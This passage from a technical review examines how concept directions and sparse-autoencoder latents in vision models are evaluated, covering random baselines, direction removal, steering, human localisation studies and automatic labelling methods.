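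TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose an edit turns a solid breast into a spotted one. If the "spotted" group switches on but the "solid" group stays on, the pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1. If "solid" switches off, as it should, the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. The maximum is therefore 2 for synCUB, but 1 for synCOCO because its edits add no attribute.

A group could also score high if it switched at random but happened to switch in the right direction more often than the wrong one. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often groups switched for attributes that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. The rate was 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They call these rates low, but 21% seems high. Some of the switching may come from flawed edits rather than flawed latents.

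Larger dictionaries can match annotations better while responding worse to edits. TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of birds matched annotations best with 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off. Beyond that, TAPAScore declined for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and at 4,096 latents for JumpReLU SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs' scores instead rose up to 2,048 latents but were lower overall. The declines were milder with DINOv2.

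One plausible reason is that a large dictionary has many latents for things that accompany an attribute, such as tennis courts, and some of these fit the annotations better than any latent for the attribute itself. Overfitting may also contribute, because the SAEs were trained only on the training images of these two datasets. On the bird photographs, larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new images worse. But on COCO, reconstruction kept improving while the responses to edits got worse, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. The largest dictionaries here were small by current standards, so we can't infer from these results what happens with tens of thousands of latents.

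### Untrained and random baselines

An SAE with random weights has learned nothing about concepts, so a measure of interpretability should give it a low score. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's activating images are, was nearly the same for all three. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which is based on predicting attributes from latents, had the same problem on bird images but not on COCO. CKNNA, which measures how well the SAE preserves each image's nearest neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random projections tend to preserve distances, so this result is not very surprising. Without training, the matching score was clearly lower and TAPAScore was almost zero.

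Pach and colleagues designed the monosemanticity score for individual latents, but this comparison averaged it over all the latents in an SAE. The average may hide a few excellent latents that only training produces. Even so, anyone who reports an average monosemanticity score as evidence that an SAE has found concepts should also report the average for an untrained SAE.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used harder baselines, in which only part of the SAE is random and training adjusts the rest. They first generated artificial embeddings from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others rare, as in real data. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly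 all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct embeddings fairly well with mostly wrong directions. This is a bigger problem than instability between runs for someone looking for a rare watermark, because a rare direction may be missing from every run.

They then trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one baseline, the writing directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the reading directions did. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, each writing direction could move, but only as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Korznikov and colleagues give these figures for the best baseline on each measure:

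| Measure | Trained SAE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, judged by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The table overstates the baselines' strength because no single baseline achieved all of these scores. With fully random writing directions, for example, a BatchTopK SAE scored only about 0.56 on editing. Across all models and baselines, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

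The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction of length one can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point r and still have a component of 0.6 along a feature f at right angles to it:

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

The embeddings of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 is therefore much closer to the feature than chance would predict. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 still allows a component of 0.31, and it lowered the editing score only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68.

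The experiments still show that good scores on these measures are poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions. This work offers little evidence about vision models. Korznikov and colleagues compared pictures that activate trained and random SAEs at four layers of CLIP, but did not measure the differences. Some trained latents looked clearer at two of the layers, while many at the other two were ambiguous.

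### Removing a direction

SwordBench tests directions by removing them from embeddings and measuring how this changes a classifier's accuracy. If the direction v has length one, removal by orthogonal projection turns the embedding z into

z̄ = z − (v · z)v

For the duck on a lake in the first section, with z = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2.0 and the new embedding is z̄ = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose removal over adding a multiple of v because the result of adding depends on the size of the multiple.

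Removing "glasses" should make no difference to a photograph of someone without glasses. Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on such images:

collateral damage = Acc(z, concept absent) − Acc(z̄, concept absent)

On CelebA, the classifier predicted whether the person was male. With DINOv2, removing an attribute's direction lowered the classifier's performance by an average of 0.02 percentage points when the direction came from the linear SVM and 15.3 points when it came from the difference in means. The contrast was similar for CLIP (0.20 and 17.6 points) and SigLIP (0.32 and 11.3 points).

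The detection scores, 0.88 and 0.83, are too close to predict such a large difference in damage. The likely cause is the tilt described earlier. In CelebA, 99.96% of the people with moustaches are men. SwordBench balances the number of photographs with and without moustaches, but not the share of men in the two groups. The difference in means for "moustache" therefore contains much of the direction for "male", and removing it also removes information the classifier depends on.

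The results on Waterbirds, an artificial version of the waterbird problem, fit this explanation. Zaigrajew and colleagues computed the background directions from birds of a single type on land and on water, so bird type could not tilt them. With CLIP, the difference in means did less damage than the SVM, at 3.4 points for "land" and 1.9 for "water" compared with 5.6 and 4.7. The order was the same with SigLIP but reversed with DINOv2. One group had only 56 training photographs, and Zaigrajew and colleagues consider the dataset low in quality. Still, unbalanced photographs may explain much of the SVM's large advantage on CelebA.

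Removal can also do damage when the direction has no tilt, because projection sets the reading v · z to zero and images without the concept rarely start with a reading of zero. If all such images have a reading of about 5, removal shifts their scores by about −5(w · v), where w contains the weights of a one-layer head, which can change predictions. Subtracting an average embedding first would reduce the problem. SwordBench leaves out LEACE, a removal method that does this, partly because LEACE also needs more images to estimate how the numbers in the embedding vary together.

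Low collateral damage alone does not show that a direction stands for its concept, because removing a random direction usually does almost no damage either. One SAE-based method in SwordBench computed practically the same direction for different facial attributes, with an average highest cosine of 1.00, so its directions do not stand for separate attributes. Its collateral damage with DINOv2 was still only 0.01 points.

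Cross-concept robustness is meant to catch such overlaps. One removes the direction of every other concept j in turn and records the worst effect on the detection of concept c:

robustness of c = minimum over j of AUC(c, after removing j) / AUC(c)

If removing "high cheekbones" lowers the AUC for "smiling" from 0.90 to 0.72, the robustness of "smiling" is at most 0.8. On CelebA with DINOv2, average robustness was 0.97 for the linear SVM, 0.82 for the difference in means and 0.62 for the method with nearly identical directions. The model's own directions for related concepts may overlap, so a low value does not necessarily mean the CAV is faulty.

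### How much accuracy does removal restore?

If a feature misleads a classifier, removing its direction should restore the lost accuracy. SwordBench measures this with pairs of images, one clean and one with the feature added. Steering disparity is the share of the loss that remains after removal:

steering disparity = [Acc(clean) − Acc(feature added, then removed)] / [Acc(clean) − Acc(feature added)]

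For example, suppose accuracy is 90% on clean images, 50% on watermarked images, and 80% on watermarked images after removing the watermark's direction. The disparity is (90 − 80)/(90 − 50) = 0.25. A disparity of 0 means that removal restored all the lost accuracy, 1 means that it restored none, and more than 1 means that it lowered accuracy further.

In one test, the feature was a class name printed across the picture, such as "husky" on a photograph of a cat. Zaigrajew and colleagues had trained the classifiers on images carrying the name of their own class, so that they would come to rely on the text. This is a planted dependency, a reliance on a known feature that experimenters build into a model. The word "husky" lowered accuracy on cats by 42 points with CLIP and 16 with SigLIP, but had no effect with DINOv2, which learns without text. In another test, the feature was noise or blur.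 These are some of the results for SigLIP:

| Direction | Detection of "husky" (F1) | Disparity, "husky" on cats | Disparity, "church" on goldfish | Disparity, shot noise | Disparity, glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| LAT | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| PCA | 0.46 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

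LAT computes the first principal component of the differences between each clean image's embedding and that of its altered copy. It detected the watermark badly but removed its effect best, while the SVM was much better at detection and much worse at removal. One would expect this if detecting a concept and controlling its effect require different directions.

However, LAT's lead over the difference in means matters little. The test set has only 50 cats, so a drop of 16 points is eight photographs, and classifying one more correctly changes the disparity by about 0.12. LAT also needs exact pairs of images. When Zaigrajew and colleagues computed it from unpaired images, its disparity for "husky" rose from 0.04 to 3.1, while the disparity for the difference in means stayed at 0.11.

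For noise and blur, PCA has the lowest disparity in some comparisons, but every method does badly in those, so their conclusion that PCA achieves optimal steering is misleading. With SigLIP, PCA's disparities of 0.93 and 0.91 mean that it restored 7% and 9% of the lost accuracy. Its best result was 0.70, for shot noise with CLIP, which still leaves 70% of the loss. With DINOv2, removing the PCA direction more than doubled the loss from shot noise, giving a disparity of 2.3.

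Yet most methods detected these corruptions almost perfectly. An embedding can encode that a photograph is noisy without containing the details hidden by the noise, and no projection can recover those details. A disparity near 1 therefore does not show that the direction fails to stand for noise. Watermarks are a fairer test because most of the cat remains visible behind the text.

Removal can also help a classifier trained on the changed embeddings. SwordBench includes photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed background directions from CLIP's embeddings and trained a new classifier. Its accuracy in unusual surroundings was 1.4 points higher with the difference in means and 1.9 points higher with the linear SVM. The AurA method produced the largest gain, 2.4 points, although the SVM had separated the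 backgrounds better.

### Activating single latents

For an SAE, one can also switch on a single latent and see what the model does. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues tested 65,536 latents this way in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They used LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to encode images and answers questions about them. They gave it a plain white image, set one latent to a fixed high value in every patch and asked for a one-word description. They measured the latent's steerability by how similar the answer was to its label. Activating a latent labelled "dishwasher" produced the answer "dishwasher", while activating one labelled "rubble" produced "shadow".

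They also scored each latent's interpretability by how well an automatic label fits its activations across many images. Of the latents, 18.8% were above average on both interpretability and steerability, 19.9% only on interpretability, 25.0% only on steerability, and 36.3% on neither.

The 18.8% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it depends on using the average as the threshold. It is also close to the 17% of latents that would be above average on both scores if the scores were unrelated. Among the interpretable latents, 49% were also steerable, compared with 41% of the others, so a good label hardly predicts whether a latent will steer the model towards the labelled concept. A latent with low steerability may still affect the model's output. One labelled "file cabinet" made LLaVA answer "fax", which suggests that the label is slightly off.

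Kulkarni and colleagues propose the concept-bottleneck SAE as a remedy. They delete the latents with the lowest combined scores and train new ones for concepts the user specifies, using approximate labels from CLIP. One part of the training objective directly rewards steerability. The new latents also help cover concepts missing from the original SAE, which had latents for 96% of a standard list of visual concepts but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. On average, interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. Part of the improvement probably comes from deleting the lowest-scoring latents, which raises the average even if the remaining latents don't change.

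### Why a successful intervention is not enough

Setting a latent to a high value on a white image creates an embedding that no photograph may ever produce. The model's response can therefore depend on a mechanism that plays no part in its normal behaviour. Suppose a network computes the waterbird score as

score = s + max(0, u − 3)

where s is how much the bird is shaped like a waterbird and u is the amount of water. If u lies between 0 and 2 in all real photographs, the second term is always zero and the network ignores water. An experimenter who adds 4 units of water to an embedding with u = 2 raises the score by 3 and concludes that the network relies on the background. Removing the water from real photographs would have shown no effect.

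Editing with an SAE raises a different problem, because an edit can succeed even if no single latent corresponds to the concept being changed. In the test that Korznikov and colleagues used, that concept is "country", and the experimenter tries to make a language model answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. A training procedure chooses which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". With tens of thousands to choose from, it can often find a combination that moves the embedding in a useful direction. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen latents can change the answer together, but not that the model uses them separately when it runs unedited.

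Removing a direction from the embeddings of real photographs avoids unnaturally large values, but the result can still mislead if the direction is tilted toward a related concept, as with "moustache" and "male". A lack of effect is weak evidence that the model ignores the concept, because the embedding may also contain the concept along a second direction, or later layers may compensate for the loss. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid such compensation by working with the final embedding, so their results may not carry over to earlier layers.

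A stricter test would combine an edited image with an intervention. Let z be the embedding of a duck on a lawn and z′ that of the same duck on a lake. One takes the lake embedding and resets only its reading along v to the value it had on the lawn:

z* = z′ − (v · (z′ − z))v

If the lake raises the waterbird score and the model's response to water lies entirely along v, resetting should return the score to its level on the lawn. Suppose the embeddings, with water first and bird shape second, are z = (0, 1) and z′ = (2, 1), and the head has weights (0.5, 1). The lake raises the score from 1 to 2. Resetting along the true water direction, (1, 0), returns the score to 1. Resetting along the tilted direction (0.8, 0.6) lowers it to 0.4, well below its level on the lawn, which shows that the direction is tilted. One would still need to repeat the test with random directions and on many pairs.

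This test uses only changes that real or realistic images produce, so it would not activate a dormant mechanism like the one above. But it depends on clean edits, because any accidental change to the duck would also alter the score. The pairs in synCUB and synCOCO would be a natural starting point. So far, Klotz and colleagues have used them to measure how latents respond, not how a classifier's predictions change. They suggest steering an attribute classifier with the matched latents as a next step.

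## Whether people can recognise and name what a direction responds to

A direction can pass the tests in the previous section and still be hard for people to understand. Experiments measure two abilities, either of which people can have without the other: predicting where in a new image a latent will be active, and saying what it responds to.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed people images that strongly activated two SAE latents. Most participants correctly named them "branches" and "water". They found it harder to predict, on a scale from 0 to 2, how active the latents would be for new images. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. This may be because short names are imprecise. Someone who gave the name "water" to a latent that responds only to ripples, for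 example, would wrongly expect it to be active for a calm lake. Seven of the 16 participants recognised nearly all the images on which a latent was inactive, and these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

People may be able to point to a pattern but not name it. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, warned participants in their user study that a concept may be visually clear but hard to name. People may also point to the right place for the wrong reason. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, note that the photographs that most activate a neuron for feathers would probably show birds. Someone who calls the neuron "bird" and points at the bird's body will usually be pointing at feathers.

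### The forced-choice test

Borowski and colleagues introduced a widely used test of whether people understand a neuron in 2021, and Zimmermann and colleagues later applied it to nine vision models. Each trial has three steps:

1. The participant sees nine images that activate the neuron very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly.
2. Two new images appear between these groups, one with a high activation and one with a low activation.
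3. The participant picks the new image that fits the high-activation group and rates their own confidence.

People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor more training data improved this. Accuracy fell sharply when the new images had slightly less extreme activations, so the 80% figure overstates how well people understood the neurons.

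Participants can also solve a trial by elimination. If the low-activation group shows corn and so does one of the new images, the other new image must be the answer, whatever the neuron responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the high-activation images with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal little about the neuron. Guessing would have given 50%, but people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

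In the original test, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. However, the reversal depends on correcting by subtraction. Suppose people understand the neuron in a share k of the trials and always get those right, and in the remaining trials do only as well as the baseline c. Their accuracy is then

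k + (1 − k)c

Solving for k gives nearly equal values, 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32. The control shows that raw accuracies are not comparable between models, but it is weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They used six vision transformers: the supervised ViT-S (small) and ViT-B (base), and base-sized versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. They call the last four "foundation models", meaning large, general-purpose pretrained models. They tested the latents of a TopK SAE trained on each model's patch embeddings, rather than neurons.

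The researchers used the same images to choose latents from every model. They drew one image at random from each of the 559 broader classes that the 1,000 ImageNet classes fall into. For each image, they picked the three latents that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction, leaving out latents active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model. Some latents came up for several images, so the number of different latents ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. A pilot study had suggested that testing many latents a few times gives a more stable average for a model than testing a few latents many times.

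For each latent, participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates it, nine photographs with high activations, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the latent is active. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Of about 440 people, the 377 who passed the quality checks gave about 13,400 responses.

In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the latent to be active. Colin and colleagues call success at this localizability. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values up to the value at the click, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

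s = 0.5 × p/m if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

Suppose a latent responds to water and the new image shows a duck on a pond. If 70% of the pixels are below the average, m = 0.7. A click on the pond with p = 0.91 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85, and a click on the duck with p = 0.35 scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, whether the latent is active in one small spot or across half the picture.

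In the second task, participants wrote a short description of what the latent responds to and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This task covered about 300 latents per model and measured what Colin and colleagues call semanticity, in two ways:

- **Plausibility** is the average cosine between CLIP's embedding of the description and its embeddings of nine image crops, each centred on the peak of a heatmap. It measures how well the words fit the pictures, not how convincing they sound.
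- **Agreement** is the average cosine between different people's descriptions of the same latent, computed with a language model that embeds sentences.

Specific descriptions score higher than general ones when the images are cropped. For one latent, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on full images, but on crops the longer description scored 0.29 and the shorter one 0.261.

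### Supervised models did better

These are the results, with localizability on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

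All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The smaller ViT-S scored about the same as DINOv3 and CLIP on localizability, but higher than both on plausibility and agreement.

People were most confident about DINOv2's latents, although the model had the lowest localizability and agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. People's confidence about what a latent represents is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

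Unstable SAEs do not explain the gap between supervised and foundation models. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and repeated the comparison using only latents from the first that had a counterpart in the second. No model's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead. The choice of images may matter more, because the researchers selected all the latents using ImageNet, and supervised vision transformers are usually trained on ImageNet's categories. Their latents may therefore correspond more often to things with everyday names, and this advantage could shrink on medical scans or satellite pictures.

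### What predicted the scores

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of the models that correlate with these scores. These are most of the rank correlations they report across the six models:

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of its latents | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Match with human similarity judgements, broad categories (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
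| The same, second dataset (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match with human similarity judgements, fine detail (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Overlap with the image regions people use | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at dividing scenes into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at grouping patches of the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

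Only the first two rows are statistically significant. Locality measures how strongly a latent's activity is concentrated on a few pixels. For a heatmap x with n pixels it is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0. The formula ignores whether the active pixels are next to each other. A second measure that does reflect this, how well the heatmap compresses as an image file, correlated significantly only with agreement.

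Locality plausibly helps because a small active region narrows down what the latent could represent. But the researchers computed locality and scored the clicks using the same kind of heatmap, which may inflate the correlation between locality and click scores. The correlation between locality and agreement is better evidence because the agreement score does not use heatmaps, although participants did see them. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on individual neurons in convolutional networks and found no reliable relationship between the local contrast of a neuron's activations and people's accuracy. Locality may therefore explain differences between models better than differences between neurons, or it may matter more for clicking than for forced choices.

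DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. This fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in other ways. Training the same model with and without the locality objective would be a better test.

Six models are very few for this kind of analysis. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test, so the THINGS results are borderline, and the researchers tested more than two dozen correlations. The small sample also makes the null results uninformative. Plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 with accuracy at dividing scenes into regions, which could reflect a real trade-off that six models are too few to establish. This hardly supports Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability and task performance are "largely orthogonal".

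### Heatmaps and CLIP as judges

The click score measures clicks against RISE heatmaps, which only estimate where a latent is active. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC. Every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but ViT-S dropped to fourth with 69.2, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B's lead over foundation models of the same size is therefore fairly robust, but the claim that supervised models in general are easier to localise depends on the heatmap method.

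Clicking at random also has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the fraction of pixels below the average, so it scores 0.5 only if half the pixels are below the average. In the pond example, the expected score is 0.4. This difference from 0.5 tends to lower the scores of latents with concentrated activity, so it cannot explain why models with local latents did better.

A more serious problem is that people do not click at random. Many ImageNet photographs have one obvious main object, and the researchers chose latents that matter for classifying the photograph. Someone who ignored the examples and always clicked on the main object might score well above 0.5. Colin and colleagues revealed the flaw in the forced-choice test by making its examples uninformative, but they do not report using the same control for their own click task. If the latents of supervised models are active on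 the main object more often, that could explain part of ViT-B's lead.

The plausibility scores come from CLIP, and individual scores range only from 0.13 to 0.35. Descriptions paired with images for a different latent score 0.19 on average, which is the chance level. The models' median scores are only 0.06 to 0.08 above it and differ from each other by at most 0.02. However, the ranking does not depend much on which model does the scoring. With each of six other vision-language models, ViT-B ranked first and SigLIP last among the base-sized models, even when SigLIP did the scoring.

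Plausibility and agreement don't test whether a description is specific enough. If everyone calls a latent that responds to feathers "bird", agreement is high, and plausibility may be too, because the crops show parts of birds. Checking the description would require new images, such as birds with their feathers hidden or feathers without a bird. Colin and colleagues note that the vision models themselves provide no reliable way to check a free-form description against a latent. Automatic labels have the same problem.

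### Ratings in the FaCT study

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead asked people how interpretable a concept looks. Their image classifier, FaCT, has a built-in SAE, and its class scores depend only on the SAE's latents. Its layers are designed so that the pixels' contributions add up exactly to a latent's activation, and the latents' contributions add up exactly to the class score. FaCT's heatmaps show these pixel contributions directly, whereas RISE estimates a latent's location by hiding parts of the image.

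The researchers randomly picked 100 latents from an early layer and 100 from a late one, plus 30 ordinary channels from each layer for comparison. Thirty-eight volunteers each rated 46 sets of ten highly activating images for interpretability, from 1 to 5. Each latent's images had two versions, with and without heatmaps, and nobody saw both. The volunteers rated the latents much higher than the channels in both layers.

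Heatmaps also helped, especially in the early layer, where they raised ratings by about half a point on average. Ratings rose by 2.5 points for a latent that responds to upward curves and by 3 points for one that responds to backgrounds. But this comparison covers only latents whose ratings averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Some of them probably got low ratings by chance and would have scored higher with a second group of raters even without heatmaps, so the true benefit is likely to be smaller.

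The ratings correlate with a measure of visual consistency. For each latent, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used DINOv2 to measure the similarity between highlighted regions of different images, then subtracted the similarity expected for random regions. Across the late-layer concepts each participant rated, the correlation was positive for all 38 people and above 0.7 for 20 of them.

Participants who rated FaCT's latents never had to name one or find it in a new image, so their ratings resemble the confidence scores collected by Colin and colleagues, which were misleading for DINOv2. Running the click task on FaCT would test whether people understand the latents, without the need for estimated heatmaps. The test would still need a control group that sees uninformative examples, to measure how often people find the right place just by clicking on the main object.

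## Putting a concept direction into words

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to name by hand as they did in the studies above, so researchers use other models to write the labels. The words can come from the images that activate a direction most, from text embeddings in the same space, or from the description a VLM gives when researchers steer its image encoder along the direction. Each method leads to its own kind of error, and the usual ways of scoring labels miss some of these errors.

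### From the most activating images

MILAN, a method from 2022, uses a captioning model trained on image regions that people had described. Given the regions E in which a neuron is most active, it looks for the description d that maximises

log P(d | E) − λ log P(d)

The second term penalises descriptions that fit almost any region. CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, doesn't need human descriptions. It uses CLIP to compute how well each word in a long list matches each image in a collection, then picks the word whose matches best follow the neuron's activations.

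The images that activate a neuron usually have more in common than the thing the neuron responds to. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, tried to remove this surplus by contrasting them with similar images that activate the neuron weakly. Their method, FALCON, labels single numbers of an embedding:

1. Collect the images for which the number is above a threshold. There must be more than ten.
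2. Crop each image to the region that affects the number most, according to a gradient heatmap.
3. Embed the crops with CLIP and find the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images.
4. Score every noun, verb, adjective and noun phrase in these captions. A word's score for one crop is the highest cosine of any of the crop's captions that contain it, or zero if none does. Its final score is the average over all crops.
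5. Find contrast images, for which the number is below its average but the rest of the embedding is close to that of the activating images.
6. Extract words from the contrast images too, and delete them from the list. The label consists of the highest-scoring words that remain.

For one number in SimCLR, an encoder trained without labels, the highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded", with scores from 0.29 down to 0.16. The contrast images also produced "white" and "dog", so FALCON deleted both. The remaining words fit the komondor, a dog breed whose coat hangs in cords. But the label depends on which contrast images are in the collection, much as a CAV depends on its negative examples.

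By these criteria, single numbers explain less than 20% of the embeddings that Kalibhat and colleagues studied, though that share depends on the threshold in the first step. Some numbers that met the criteria were still high for images of unrelated things. In one DINO encoder, number 763 was high for fly agaric mushrooms and corals, and number 1927 was high for rockets and morels. Images for which both numbers were high showed only morels. When number 763 was paired with number 1007 instead, the images showed coral reefs.

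To find such groups automatically, one lists which numbers are above the threshold for each image and groups the images with the same list. One then keeps the groups that have more than ten images and whose CLIP embeddings are similar enough on average. These groups are fairly weak evidence that concepts are directions that don't line up with single neurons. One would expect to find them if that were true, but requiring two numbers to be high will often leave a more uniform set of images than requiring one, and the similarity requirement removes the groups that are not uniform.

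In a user study of 115 features, participants chose FALCON's words as the best description 86.4% of the time and MILAN's 13.5% of the time. This comparison favored FALCON because participants judged the labels against activating and contrast images, the same kinds of images FALCON had used to build its labels.

A more recent approach shows the images directly to a VLM. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the 25 images that most activate each latent and asks what they share. This approach needs no list of captions or words, but a VLM can be misled by surroundings that the images share too.

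### From text embeddings

In a model like CLIP, one can label a direction with the word whose text embedding is closest to it in direction. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains the model itself to produce sparse embeddings and names each entry after the words, from a list of 98,619, that activate it most. For most entries, these words matched the images that activated the entry most. The images for the "dog" entry included photographs, logos and pictures of text.

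One can also start from the words. SpLiCE, which *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) introduced, rewrites an image embedding z as a sum of text embeddings of one- or two-word concepts. It chooses non-negative amounts c that minimise

‖z − Dc‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + …)

where the columns of D are the text embeddings. This resembles an SAE with a fixed dictionary. Every direction has a label from the start, so the uncertainty moves elsewhere: the image encoder's own directions may not match those of the words.

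The modality gap can make this calculation fail completely. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and the third only separates images from text. "Duck" is (1, 0, 1), "water" is (0, 1, 1) and a photograph of a duck on a lake is (1, 1, −1). Adding either word brings one of the first two numbers closer to the photograph's but moves the third further away. The non-negative sum with the smallest error contains neither word. SpLiCE therefore first subtracts the average image embedding from each image and the average text embedding from each word. If these averages are (0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1), "duck" becomes (1, 0, 0), "water" becomes (0, 1, 0) and the photograph becomes (1, 1, 0), which is the sum of the two words.

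Subtracting averages doesn't help with concepts that only one of the two encoders represents. To find out which concepts images and text share, Dhimoïla and colleagues start from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption. If a latent k stands for a shared concept, its activation aₖ should satisfy

average of aₖ² over images = average of aₖ² over captions

One method adds a small term to SAE training that rewards similar activations for an image and its caption. On artificial data in which shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, this raised the accuracy of the recovered activation patterns from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, SAEs did equally well with and without the term, so it does not seem to create false shared concepts.

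In six models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, most of the resulting latents were active for both images and text, and represented things like colours, objects and actions. Latents active for only one modality often represented its peculiarities, such as bad cropping in images or patterns of names in text. A text-based method will still return the closest word for a bad-cropping direction, even if no word is close, so it would be sensible to report the cosine along with the word.

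Which latents count as shared depends partly on the SAE's training. With an ordinary SAE on the smaller of two CLIP models, the latents active for both modalities explained only a third as much of the alignment between images and captions as the other latents did. With the extra term, they explained four times as much. The two SAEs reconstructed the embeddings about equally well (86% and 84% of the variance), so reconstruction gives little reason to prefer either SAE's account of which latents are shared.

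Instead of latents, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, labelled CLIP's attention heads, the components that combine information from different patches. CLIP's image embedding is a sum of contributions from its layers, and in the model they studied most, nearly all of the direct contribution that matters for classification comes from the 64 heads in the last four attention layers. Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes each head with sentences from a pool of 3,498 that ChatGPT had written:

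1. Compute the head's contribution for many images.
2. Compute the dot product of each contribution with each sentence's embedding, and pick the sentence for which the dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Subtract that sentence's direction from the contributions and from the other sentences, and repeat.

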